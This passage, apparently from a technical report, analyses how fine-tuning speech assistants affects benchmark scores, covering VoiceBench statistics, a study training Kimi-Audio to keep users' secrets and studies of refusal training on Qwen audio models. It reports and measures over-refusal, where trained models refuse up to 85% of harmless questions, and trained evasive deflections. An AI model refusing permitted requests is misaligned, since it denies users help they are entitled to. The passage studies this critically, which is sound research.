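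Assistants with Whisper encoders tended to respond similarly to these disturbances. VITA, which has a different encoder, was more fragile. Its CommonEval rating was 2.15 with the original recordings but 3.21 when a synthetic voice read the same questions, while the other five systems gained at most 0.21. This suggests that much of an assistant's robustness comes from its encoder, so fine-tuning the encoder could plausibly make the assistant less robust. The overall score leaves out the tests with added disturbances, so it would reflect such a loss only through whatever noise is in the original recordings.

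### Ceilings and floors

The best models now score around 90 overall on VoiceBench. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives 93.1 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and 88.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open model, averages 89.4 over nine subsets. It has little room to improve on three of them, since it refuses every AdvBench request, gets 93% on OpenBookQA and has a mean rating of 4.75 on AlpacaEval. It has more room on MMSU (82%) and SD-QA (71%). Models that can listen while they speak often score much lower. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports an average of 55.1 for one such model.

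A score near 100 leaves little room to show improvement. It can still fall, but some forgetting may go undetected because a strong model can lose some ability and still answer easy questions correctly. AdvBench also doesn't detect whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, since a model that refuses all 520 harmful ones keeps its perfect score either way.

Scores near chance are a worse problem because they have little room to fall. Guessing gets about 25% on the four-option questions in MMSU and OpenBookQA, and about 50% on BBH, whose puzzles have two possible answers. The Motion-Omni model scores 27.4% on MMSU, 26.6% on OpenBookQA and 51.0% on BBH. Further training could badly damage its reasoning without lowering those scores by more than a point or two.

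### The sampling error of a score

A model that gets 60% on IFEval would probably get a slightly different score on another 345 requests of the same kind. If it has probability p of getting each item right, a single result (0 or 1) has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of such samples would give a score within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true level. With p = 0.6, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points for IFEval's 345 items and 0.9 for MMSU's 3,074.

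The scores before and after training both have this error. If the two tests used different questions, their variances would add, and a drop would have to exceed

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

to stand out from chance at the usual 5% level. That is 7.3 points on IFEval and 2.4 on MMSU. A fall from 60% to 55% would therefore be convincing on MMSU but not on IFEval. (IFEval's published score averages four related percentages, so the formula is only approximate there.)

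For the judged subsets, the standard error is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by √n. If ratings have a standard deviation of one grade, CommonEval's standard error is 0.07 grades, or 1.4 points out of 100. A drop between two separate samples must then exceed 3.9 points to count.

### Comparing the same questions

VoiceBench uses the same questions each time, so scores from before and after fine-tuning can be compared question by question. This is much more sensitive than treating the two scores as independent, because the difficulty of the questions affects both in the same way. The evidence of a change comes from the questions whose result changed.

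Let b be the number of questions the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and c the number that went the other way. If training made no real difference, each changed question would be equally likely to fall into either group. The test statistic, from what statisticians call McNemar's test, is

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

and a value above 1.96 is unlikely to be chance. Suppose a model passes 207 of IFEval's 345 requests before training and 190 afterwards, a drop of 4.9 points. If it lost 25 and gained 8, z is 17/√33, or about 3.0, which is strong evidence of a loss. If it lost 60 and gained 43, z is 17/√103, or about 1.7, which isn't.

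If the results change on a share q of the n questions, the smallest convincing drop is about 1.96√(q/n). The table compares this paired threshold with the one for separate samples. It assumes a score of 60% and, for the paired threshold, that 10% of results change.

| Subset | Items | Standard error of one score | Smallest convincing drop, separate samples | Smallest convincing drop, same questions |
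|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 345 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 455 | 2.3 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| SD-QA | 553 | 2.1 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| BBH | 1,000 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| MMSU | 3,074 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

All figures except the item counts are in percentage points. The separate-samples threshold equals the paired threshold when 48% of results change, which is how often two independent attempts at 60% accuracy would disagree. A lightly fine-tuned model's results should differ from the original model's much less often than that.

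The paired test needs the result for every question, but most papers publish only averages. Readers then have to use the wider threshold, and a drop smaller than that may still be real.

If the true loss equals the threshold, the measured drop will exceed it only about half the time. On IFEval, the true loss must be about 10.4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected with separate samples, or 4.8 points with the same questions. So an unchanged score on a small subset is weak evidence that nothing was lost.

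The opposite mistake becomes more likely with more subsets. If training changed nothing and the eight results were independent, there would still be a 34% chance that at least one subset moved past its threshold, up or down. Raising the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.7 lowers that chance to roughly 5%.

The overall score is steadier because it averages over all the items. With 60% on the five subsets in the table, 98% on AdvBench and a standard deviation of one grade on the judged subsets, its standard error is about 0.6 points and the threshold for separate samples is about 1.7 points. An overall drop of 3 points would therefore be convincing, although it wouldn't show which ability had declined.

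### What the judge and the scoring code add

Chen and colleagues checked their automatic grades against three human annotators, using 50 answers from each of AlpacaEval, CommonEval and SD-QA. On AlpacaEval and CommonEval, the automatic grades had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the human ones. On SD-QA, GPT-4o-mini's grades matched the human ones 92% of the time and PANDA's 94%. However, the answers were spread evenly over the grades, with ten at each level in AlpacaEval, whereas strong models get mostly 4s and 5s. Those are harder to tell apart, so the correlation for strong models' answers is probably lower.

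Errors in a yes-or-no check also make real losses look smaller. If the check is wrong with probability e in either direction, a true accuracy of p appears as

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

With a judge error rate of e = 0.08, a true loss of 10 points appears as a loss of 8.4. Newer judges make mistakes too. *A Composable Evaluation System for Reproducible Omni-Modal Foundation Model Evaluation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on 1,566 answers that people had already checked. GPT-5.5 judged 90.2% of them correctly, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini 82.8%.

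A judge may also rate the same answer differently on a second pass. Suppose these repeated ratings have a standard deviation of half a grade. Over CommonEval's 200 items, this alone gives the difference between two runs a standard error of 1 point out of 100. Using the same questions in both runs doesn't cancel this noise, because the judge rates the old and new answers separately. Averaging several ratings of each answer reduces the noise, but it wouldn't help if the judge changed between the two tests, since a newer version might rate every answer lower.

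The scoring code can affect the result more than any of this. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, Lee and colleagues ran the same answers from a small Qwen2.5-Omni model through two evaluation toolkits, which gave scores of 82.2 and 25.6. When a language model judged the answers by meaning, the scores were 84.3 and 84.6. VoiceBench also relies on text matching when it looks for answer letters and refusal phrases, so a before-and-after comparison needs the same prompts, generation settings and scoring code both times.

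Even with perfect scoring, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning measures the effect of only one training run. Fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order could produce a different drop in score. To show that a training method causes forgetting, and not just that one trained model has forgotten something, a developer needs to repeat the training several times and measure how much the drop varies.

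## What did a speech model lose when it was trained to keep users' secrets?

Kimi-Audio got clearly worse at general tasks when Wang and colleagues trained it only on dialogues about secrets, but changed much less when they added other tasks to the training data. Their VoxPrivacy study, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares Moonshot's original model with a privacy-only version and a mixed-data version also trained on general tasks such as transcription. On clean English recordings, the privacy-only version got 6.02% of words wrong, compared with 1.28% for the original and 1.23% for the mixed-data version.

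### Three tiers of secrecy

The test dialogues come in three tiers. In Tier 1, the user forbids the assistant to tell anyone, and it should then refuse everyone, including that user. Tiers 2 and 3 are the cases described earlier, in which only the user who confided should get an answer. In Tier 2 that user asks for secrecy, and in Tier 3 the model has to infer that the user wants it.

The benchmark has 2,369 items in each tier, half English and half Chinese, and about 33 hours of audio in all. A language model wrote the secrets, which range from academic records to illicit acts, and a speech synthesiser converted them to audio. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has since widened the question to requests that become unsafe or unfair because of who is speaking, how they sound or where they are.

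An LLM judge classifies each answer as a sensible response that keeps the secret, a response that reveals it, or an invalid response. Invalid responses include answers in the wrong language, mere repetitions of the question, vague deflections, and confident statements of a wrong detail. Accuracy counts only the valid answers, so it has to be read together with the invalid-response rate.

### The training data

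| Training material | Hours |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 dialogues | 1,538 |
| Tier 2 dialogues | 1,543 |
| Tier 3 dialogues | 717 |
| Similar dialogues with no secret | 544 |
| Transcription | 1,000 |
| Spoken questions with ordinary answers | 500 |
| Questions about sounds and music | 100 |
| Emotion recognition | 50 |
| Sound classification | 50 |

The dialogues total 4,342 hours and the five general tasks add 1,700, which is 28% of the combined hours. Wang and colleagues round this to 30%.

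Few of the desired answers in their examples are open refusals. One user says they avoid freeways because of a car accident and asks the assistant not to tell anyone else. When another speaker asks why the user avoids them, the desired reply is "Maybe you don't need freeways often." In a Tier 1 example, the assistant claims not to recall any mention of the user's scar. If this behaviour spread to ordinary requests, the model would give vague or forgetful answers, and a program that looks for apologies would miss most of them.

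According to Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning updated the audio encoder and the adaptor. The backbone's weights therefore stayed the same, and the model could learn to keep secrets only by changing the speech vectors the backbone received. Fine-tuning made one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001, the rate at which Moonshot had begun its own supervised fine-tuning.

Changing the encoder is a slightly surprising way to teach a rule about who may know what, because Kimi-Audio normally encodes each turn of a conversation separately and leaves the backbone to compare the voices. The original model was poor at this comparison. It could tell whether two recordings came from the same speaker 61% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training plausibly made the encoder represent voices more distinctly, in a form that the unchanged backbone could already use. An encoder that has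 changed this much could easily represent other things differently too.

### How well the model learned to keep secrets

The table compares the original with the mixed-data version. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, mixed-data | Invalid answers, original | Invalid answers, mixed-data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, English | 73.04 | 88.11 | 2.40 | 5.06 |
| Tier 1, Chinese | 38.26 | 79.43 | 16.42 | 9.13 |
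| Tier 2, English | 49.61 | 83.93 | 3.28 | 1.85 |
| Tier 2, Chinese | 50.25 | 79.34 | 14.54 | 4.13 |
| Tier 3, English | 50.13 | 77.57 | 0.76 | 2.27 |
| Tier 3, Chinese | 51.60 | 82.88 | 17.78 | 2.21 |
| No secret, English | 91.86 | 96.99 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| No secret, Chinese | 92.28 | 95.16 | 9.79 | 0.99 |

A model that ignores the voice gets about 50% in Tier 2, which is where the original started. The study also reports recall, the share of strangers from whom the model withheld the secret, and precision, the share of its withheld answers that it was right to withhold. If owners and strangers ask equally often, these two figures give the share of owners whom the model wrongly turned away:

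$$\text{owners refused} = \text{recall} \times \left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)$$

On English Tier 2, the original model's recall was 72.6% and its precision 49.9%, so it withheld the secret from about 73% of both strangers and owners. After training, the model withheld it from 80% of strangers and about 14% of owners. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 76.05% on this test, and a text model given perfect speaker labels reached 88.37%.

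By the same arithmetic, the mixed-data version's precision and recall in Chinese Tier 3 imply an accuracy of about 75%, well below the published 82.88%, so the published figure may be wrong. Either figure is a large gain over the original.

The model also improved on human voices. Eighteen volunteers recorded 586 utterances from the scripts, and English Tier 2 accuracy on these rose from 48.89% to 87.68%. Accuracy on the synthetic version fell by 6.4 points, to 77.5%, when the stranger's voice closely resembled the owner's.

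The invalid-response rates are also a small test of forgetting, because they measure whether the model can still hold a coherent conversation. In Chinese they fell in every tier, from between 10% and 18% to between 1% and 9%. In English the change varied by tier. The rate roughly doubled in Tier 1 and tripled in Tier 3, and with about 1,185 English items in each tier, neither rise is likely to be chance. Still, counting every invalid answer as a failure hardly changes the results, and the English Tier 1 score would still rise from 71% to 84%.

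On the dialogues with no secret, the mixed-data version gave fewer invalid answers and more correct ones in both languages, so it evidently hadn't started treating every question about an earlier remark as a request for a secret. But its training data included 544 hours of dialogues in exactly this form, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other harmless requests.

### What the privacy-only version lost

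Wang and colleagues then ran all three versions on standard tests of general ability. LibriSpeech has a clean and a harder test set of English audiobook recordings. FLEURS and Common Voice contain sentences that volunteers read aloud, and WenetSpeech contains Mandarin from the internet and from meetings. MELD tests emotion recognition, VocalSound tests recognition of noises such as coughs, and MMAU asks questions about sounds, music and speech. Lower is better in the transcription rows, which give error rates (of characters for Chinese), and higher is better in the last three rows.

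| Test | Original | Mixed-data | Privacy-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 1.28 | 1.23 | 6.02 |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 2.49 | 2.53 | 7.41 |
| FLEURS, Chinese | 2.69 | 2.90 | 5.80 |
| FLEURS, English | 4.44 | 3.68 | 8.37 |
| Common Voice, Chinese | 13.61 | 5.61 | 16.13 |
| Common Voice, English | 8.76 | 8.78 | 11.60 |
| WenetSpeech, internet | 5.45 | 4.99 | 9.55 |
| WenetSpeech, meetings | 6.48 | 5.38 | 11.27 |
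| MELD | 59.07 | 59.96 | 50.36 |
| VocalSound | 94.42 | 94.29 | 85.92 |
| MMAU, average | 63.27 | 62.63 | 61.07 |

The privacy-only version did worse than the original on every test. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, it made about 60 errors per thousand words, up from 13. Its score fell by 8.7 points on emotion recognition, 8.5 on vocal sound recognition, and only 2.2 on MMAU.

These losses meet the earlier definition of forgetting, but the kind of failure behind them is less clear. The encoder may now represent speech less accurately, so the model gets a few more words wrong in every recording. Or the model may transcribe most recordings as well as before but sometimes do something else, such as answer the speaker.

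The pattern of errors gives a slight reason to favour the second explanation. Suppose the model produced no usable transcript for a share s of recordings and was otherwise unchanged. The new error rate would be

$$W_{\text{after}} = (1-s)\,W_{\text{before}} + s \times 100$$

For clean LibriSpeech, s is 4.8%. For the other seven transcription tests it lies between 2.9% and 5.1%, although their original error rates range from 2.5% to 13.6%. Errors did not rise much more on difficult recordings than on easy ones, and Chinese Common Voice, the hardest test for the original model, had the smallest absolute rise. This suggests that the model wasn't simply recognising speech less accurately, since one might expect that to affect difficult recordings much more. However, a general decline in recognition could produce similar totals by coincidence. Reading a hundred of the transcripts would probably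 settle the question.

SALMONN needed only 12 more training steps to start following instructions again. A model that answers when it should transcribe might recover as quickly, but an encoder that has lost acoustic detail would need more retraining.

### Why the mixed-data scores look so good

The mixed-data version matched or beat the original on most of these tests, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it gained the new skill with minimal impact on the old ones. However, its general training data came from several of the same corpora as the tests. These included LibriSpeech, FLEURS, Common Voice and WenetSpeech for transcription, MELD for emotion, and VocalSound for sound. Even if the team kept the test recordings out of training, the model was still trained on the same tasks with the same kinds of recording.

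Some of the scores seem to result from that practice. The error rate on Chinese Common Voice fell from 13.61% to 5.61%, which reflects new learning rather than retention. An unchanged score elsewhere might therefore combine some forgetting with some relearning. This hardly matters to a developer who only needs a working product, but it matters for predicting what happens to abilities that the developer didn't think to practise.

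On MMAU, the only test in the table whose name doesn't appear in the list of training corpora, the mixed-data version scored 0.6 points below the original, and the privacy-only version scored 1.6 points below the mixed-data version. The general data seems to have helped here too, but much less than on the transcription tests.

### The VoiceBench results

VoiceBench offers a more independent check. The mixed-data version was trained on 500 hours of spoken question answering, but the questions were synthetic speech made from unrelated text data sets. The one overlap is that Chen and colleagues took VoiceBench's CommonEval recordings from Common Voice, which was also in the transcription data.

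The last column below gives the threshold for separate samples of questions, again assuming a standard deviation of one grade for AlpacaEval and CommonEval. All changes are on the 100-point scale.

| Subset | Original | Mixed-data | Change, in points | Smallest convincing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.96 | +2.2 | 2.2 |
| CommonEval (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.51 | −4.4 | 3.9 |
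| SD-QA | 58.70 | 59.52 | +0.8 | 5.8 |
| MMSU | 61.89 | 59.74 | −2.2 | 2.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.11 | 85.62 | +0.5 | 4.6 |
| IFEval | 57.48 | 55.29 | −2.2 | 7.4 |
| AdvBench | 99.61 | 99.42 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of all seven | 73.5 | 72.7 | −0.8 | 1.7 |

The averages in the bottom row differ from those published by Wang and colleagues, which cover only the last three subsets. They report 80.73 for the original, which is (85.11 + 57.48 + 99.61) / 3, and 80.11 for the mixed-data version. The four omitted subsets include CommonEval and MMSU, two of the three with the largest drops. Averaging all seven subsets gives about 73.5 and 72.7, which lowers the scores by about 7 points but hardly changes the loss, from 0.6 points to 0.8.

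The overall loss of 0.8 points is well within sampling error, and so is the drop on IFEval, which amounts to about eight requests out of 345. Comparing the results request by request would make the IFEval drop statistically significant only if fewer than about 4% of the requests had gone from pass to fail or from fail to pass.

The MMSU drop is probably real. It falls just short of statistical significance when the two versions' results are treated as separate samples, but both versions answered the same 3,074 questions, and the mixed-data version got about 66 fewer right. In a paired comparison, that difference would be significant if fewer than 37% of the questions changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which is likely for a model and its fine-tuned copy. If 15% changed, for example, z would be about 3.

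CommonEval is harder to judge. Its drop of 0.22 grades passes the threshold, but wouldn't if the ratings had a standard deviation above 1.12 grades. The rise on AlpacaEval is statistically almost as strong. With seven subsets, one such change could easily occur by chance.

If the CommonEval drop is real, the training may have moved the encoder towards synthetic speech. All the dialogues about secrets used synthetic voices, as does AlpacaEval, while CommonEval uses human recordings. But SD-QA also uses human recordings, and its score didn't fall. Alternatively, the deflections in the privacy data may have made some ordinary answers vaguer, which a judge would mark down. Reading the individual answers could distinguish between these explanations, which the average scores can't do.

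The backbone kept its weights, so the model shouldn't know less law or physics than before. Its lower MMSU score has to come from how the spoken question reaches the backbone. MMSU has VoiceBench's longest questions, averaging 53 words and almost 24 seconds, which gives a slightly altered encoder more chances to cause a mistake. But OpenBookQA's questions are nearly as long, and the model's score on them rose a little. The typed version of VoiceBench would be a useful check.

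The large losses and the VoiceBench scores come from different models, because the VoiceBench comparison leaves out the version trained only on privacy data. The study therefore doesn't show how far VoiceBench scores fall after privacy training alone, or how much of that fall the general data prevented.

### A baseline below Moonshot's own

Moonshot's own report on Kimi-Audio gives noticeably higher VoiceBench scores for the same model than Wang and colleagues measured.

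| Subset | Original, as Moonshot measured it | Original, as Wang and colleagues measured it |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 4.46 | 3.85 |
| CommonEval | 3.97 | 3.73 |
| SD-QA | 63.12 | 58.70 |
| MMSU | 62.17 | 61.89 |
| OpenBookQA | 83.52 | 85.11 |
| IFEval | 61.10 | 57.48 |
| AdvBench | 100.00 | 99.61 |
| Average of all seven | 76.9 | 73.5 |

Two teams' scores for the same model differ by 3.4 points, more than four times the loss attributed to fine-tuning. About half of that gap comes from AlpacaEval, where the scores differ by 0.61 grades, more than sampling error can explain. The teams' transcription results agree much better, with both reporting 1.28% for clean LibriSpeech recordings and the same two figures for FLEURS. The gap therefore probably comes from how the teams generated or graded conversational answers rather than from a faulty copy of the model. They may have used different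 prompts, generation settings or versions of the judge.

Comparing scores across the two sources gives contradictory results. The mixed-data version's published average of 80.11 is about 3 points above Moonshot's 76.9 for the original, which suggests that learning to keep secrets improved the model. Its corrected average of 72.7 is about 4 points below Moonshot's figure, which suggests the opposite. Only the comparison within the study, which shows a loss of about 0.8 points, keeps the testing conditions the same.

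The published OpenBookQA score of 85.11% doesn't match any whole number of right answers out of 455, since 387 would give 85.05% and 388 would give 85.27%. The team may have averaged several runs or left out some questions. Either would shift the thresholds slightly but wouldn't change which drops are convincing.

### Is 30% the right share of general data?

Wang and colleagues describe 30% general data as the suitable balance for preventing forgetting while maximising privacy performance, and cite the comparison with the privacy-only version to demonstrate this. That comparison covers only two settings, no general data and roughly 30%. It supports the claim that this mixture is far better than no general data, but it can't show that 30% is better than 5% or 50%. A much smaller share might have protected transcription equally well.

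The comparison also covers only half of the claim. The study reports the privacy-only version's results on the tests of general ability, but not on the three tiers. Without those results, readers can't tell whether adding general data made the model less reliable at keeping secrets or whether there was no trade-off to balance.

The percentage also depends on the unit. Wang and colleagues count hours of audio, but the training loss adds up over the tokens of the desired answers. At 150 words a minute, 1,000 hours of transcription contain about 9 million words for the model to produce. The benchmark's dialogues last 13 to 19 seconds. If the training dialogues are similar, the 3,800 hours about secrets contain roughly 800,000 dialogues, and at a dozen words per final answer, the answers also total 9 to 10 million words. By this rough estimate, transcription alone gave the model about as many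 words to learn from as all the dialogues about secrets. A developer who used the same 30% with a different kind of general data could end up with a very different mixture of training tokens.

Each version also comes from a single training run, as far as the published results show. This matters little for the transcription losses, because they are large and appear across eight test sets in two languages. But a second run could plausibly reverse the direction of differences as small as those on VoiceBench. If both versions made one pass through their data, less training doesn't explain the mixed-data version's better scores, because it trained on all the same dialogues plus another 1,700 hours.

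Finding the right share would require training runs at, say, 0%, 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, each tested on the three tiers and VoiceBench. Dropping one general task at a time would also help. For example, removing the 500 hours of spoken questions would show whether training on transcription alone is enough to keep a model good at conversation.

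## What does training a speech model to refuse or to ignore bystanders cost?

Training a speech model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless questions and be less helpful in conversation. The extent depends heavily on the training method. Yang and colleagues at Monash University trained Alibaba's Qwen-Audio to refuse harmful requests in several ways. Its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless questions it refused, was 1.14% before training and ranged from 0.40% to 85.49% afterwards.

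### Four kinds of supervised refusal training

The team compared four supervised strategies on Qwen-Audio and its successors, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The first used 1,400 spoken questions, some harmful and some not, each with a complete safe answer.

The other three strategies used 700 harmful questions. Two trained the model only on the first token of its answer. For a harmful question the target was "I", as in "I'm sorry", and for a harmless one it was the first token the original model would have produced. In one, the harmless questions were near-copies of the harmful ones, made by a language model that changed one to three words, as in the example about teaching a dog to befriend cats. In the other, they were unrelated questions such as "What is hot cold cognition?" The last strategy also used the near-copies, but put up to ten tokens of an answer before the refusal to teach the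 model to refuse even after it had started to comply.

The table also includes a fifth method, which the team designed. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, here for spoken questions with a short written prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Qwen-Audio, attack success | Qwen-Audio, over-refusal | Qwen2-Audio, attack success | Qwen2-Audio, over-refusal | Qwen2.5-Omni, attack success | Qwen2.5-Omni, over-refusal |
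|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.65 | 1.14 | 28.11 | 1.31 | 10.00 | 1.66 |
| Full answers | 24.86 | 0.40 | 19.66 | 0.74 | 34.00 | 0.29 |
| First token, near-copies | 7.60 | 7.83 | 2.63 | 10.11 | 2.23 | 6.17 |
| First token, unrelated questions | 2.11 | 18.06 | 1.94 | 16.63 | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| Delayed refusal | 0.34 | 85.49 | 2.51 | 16.69 | 1.94 | 34.23 |
| Representation method | 7.54 | 2.51 | 5.94 | 2.06 | 2.06 | 2.17 |

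Delayed refusal was the most effective strategy for stopping attacks on Qwen-Audio. The model almost never gave a harmful answer, but it also refused 85% of harmless questions.

Training on full answers had nearly the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-Omni. The model refused fewer harmless questions than before, but the attack success rate rose from 10% to 34%, so it lost some of its existing safety behaviour. This strategy also made all three models less safe on typed questions.

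Yang and colleagues combine the two rates into a single figure, net safety improvement:

$$\mathrm{NSI} = (A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})$$

A is the attack success rate and R is the over-refusal rate. From the figures in the table, Qwen-Audio gets 42.4 with first-token training on near-copies and −28.0 with delayed refusal.

This measure weights a point of attack success and a point of over-refusal equally, although most requests are harmless. First-token training on near-copies gives Qwen2-Audio a respectable score of 16.7. If 1% of requests were harmful and the rest resembled the harmless test questions, the training would prevent about 25 harmful answers and cause about 870 extra refusals per 10,000 requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answers are, which the measure doesn't account for.

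### The representation method and its weight penalty

The team's own method needs no written answers. It changes the vector that the backbone produces in its last layer just before the first token of the answer, using the loss

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{d \in D_h \cup D_b} \big\| V_\theta(d) - V^{\text{target}}(d) \big\|^2 + \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

D_h and D_b are the harmful questions and their harmless near-copies, and V_θ(d) is the vector for question d. The target is the original model's vector plus a fixed "safety vector" s for harmful questions, or minus s for harmless ones. The first term therefore pushes the vectors for harmful questions towards refusal and those for harmless questions away from it.

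To find s, the team gave the original model the harmful questions with an added instruction to refuse, averaged the resulting vectors, and subtracted the average for the harmless questions. This difference also reflects what the questions are about, so they kept only the components that most increase the score of the token "I". For example, if three components differ by 2, −1 and 0.5, and their weights in that score are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, they contribute 0.6, −0.4 and 0.1. The method could then keep the first and third and set the second to zero.

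Keeping more components made the models safer but increased over-refusal. The team kept the top 51% for Qwen-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni and the top 25% for Qwen2-Audio. They seem to have chosen these percentages using the same test results they report, which could make the method look slightly better than it is.

The last term in the loss, the weight penalty, is the squared distance between the new weights θ and the original weights θ₀. In the curvature formula for forgetting, damage to old tasks also grows with this squared distance. But the penalty treats all directions alike, so a large harmless change is penalised more than a small damaging one.

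The team measured the effect on conversation with the chat part of AIR-Bench, an audio benchmark that rates the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 10.

| Model | Original | First token, near-copies | Representation method | Representation method without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 6.03 | 5.56 | 5.43 | 4.66 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.86 | 6.83 | 6.83 | 6.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 5.59 | 5.24 | 5.53 | 5.51 |

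Qwen-Audio lost 10% of its score with the penalty and 23% without it. For the other two models, the penalty changed the score by at most 0.07 points, which could easily be noise. Qwen-Audio may have needed larger changes because it was the least safe to begin with, and its vectors for harmful and harmless questions were mixed together. The penalty also limited over-refusal, most clearly in Qwen2-Audio, where the rate was 2.06% with it and 9.14% without.

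Extra refusals probably don't explain Qwen-Audio's lower chat score. With the penalty, its over-refusal rate rose by only 1.4 percentage points. If refusals rose by the same amount on AIR-Bench and each scored zero, they would lower the score by less than 0.1 points, but it fell by 0.6. Most of the drop must then come from worse answers, which supports the team's view that the model had forgotten some of its conversational ability.

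The supervised runs also used the penalty, so the results don't show how much supervised training would degrade the model's existing abilities without it. The study also doesn't report AIR-Bench scores for delayed refusal, the strategy that caused the most over-refusal.

### Why near-identical questions help

The two first-token strategies differ only in the harmless questions they use. Using near-copies instead of unrelated questions lowered over-refusal from 18.06% to 7.83% on Qwen-Audio, and by 6.5 and 1.8 points on the other two models. Attack success was somewhat higher with near-copies.

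The earlier two-weight model, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, also shows why this works. Here an output of 1 means refuse and 0 means answer. Let x₁ be 1 when the question is about training a dog, and x₂ be 1 when it mentions killing. Both weights start at zero. The harmful question has input (1, 1) and target 1, so training raises both weights equally, to 0.5. The harmless question about training a dog to befriend cats has input (1, 0), so its output is 0.5, halfway to a refusal, although it was never in the training data.

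Adding "What is hot cold cognition?" changes nothing, because both its inputs are zero. Adding the question about befriending cats, with target 0, leaves (0, 1) as the only solution that fits both examples. The two dog questions are a contrastive pair, meaning they are nearly identical but need different responses, so the model can't use what they share to decide when to refuse.

Text models show the same problem to a greater degree. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two text models refused more plain harmless prompts after training only on adversarial harmful ones. The refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 32–36% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.1% to 44–55% in the 3-billion-parameter model.

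Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced such refusals in text models to harmless parts of the harmful training examples. They define a refusal trigger as what remains of a harmful request once its harmful content is removed. For a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, the trigger is a request to get documents from the cabinet legally. After training on harmful examples alone, a Llama model that had refused 3.6% of these triggers refused all of them, along with 96% of loose rewrites that dropped details such as the cabinet. When harmless examples made up 80% of the weight in the loss, the model still refused 71% of the triggers but only 45% of the loose rewrites, so a request's similarity to the harmful training data mattered.

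Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training examples. One had about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca data set, and the other had 248 requests based on the triggers. The table shows the results for the Llama model, in percent.

| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 trigger-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, school maths problems | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
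| Refusals, database queries | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Refusals, general requests (Koala) | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| Refusals, harmless requests that sound harmful (OR-Bench) | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Attack success (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |

A small set of closely matched examples did far more to prevent over-refusal than a set almost 90 times larger, though the model still refused general requests four times as often as before training. When the team loosened the match by building the harmless set from rewrites that could each omit one detail, the refusal rate for general requests rose back to 55%.

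*Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers a geometric explanation. In a middle layer of a Llama text model, harmless prompts that sound harmful lie between the clusters of ordinary harmless prompts and harmful prompts. Unrelated harmless questions are already far from the boundary between harmless and harmful, so training on them gives the model little information about where that boundary should be. Dabas and colleagues also found that some wrongly refused prompts need a larger shift than others before the model will answer, and that training towards the same shift for every prompt made their model incoherent. The Monash method uses one fixed vector for every question, which might partly explain why Qwen-Audio's chat score fell so far without the weight penalty.

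Contrastive pairs aren't enough. Delayed refusal used the same pairs as the more successful first-token strategy, but still led Qwen-Audio to refuse most harmless questions. The form of the desired answer seems to matter as well. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split the refusals used to train text models into a stock sentence and an explanation. It found that the stock sentence encourages models to rely on superficial cues. Training on the explanation alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. First-token training, by contrast, teaches only the opening of the stock sentence.

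### When background sound makes a request harmless

The Monash team's test questions came from text, so the harmless ones can be recognised from the words alone. With real audio, whether a request is harmless may depend on the background sound. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) combines speech that sounds harmful with background sound that makes it innocent, in settings such as sports, cooking and emergencies. People who checked a sample judged 92% of the spoken requests harmful on their own and 95% harmless with the background.

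The 12 models tested on AOR-Bench refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of its harmless recordings. Qwen2-Audio had the lowest rate, though it refused only 1.3% of harmless questions in the Monash study. Kimi-Audio refused 2.5% of the cooking recordings but 64% of the farming ones. These rates are for released models, so they don't measure the effect of any particular round of training. But running AOR-Bench before and after refusal training could reveal over-refusal that a test made from written questions would miss.

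### Training a model to ignore bystanders

Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark called SH-Bench (for "selective hearing") and a matching training set of 3,768 recordings. Each training recording mixes two or three minutes of a main speaker with a shorter, quieter passage from a bystander, both taken from recorded meetings. There are about 75,000 questions, half about each speaker.

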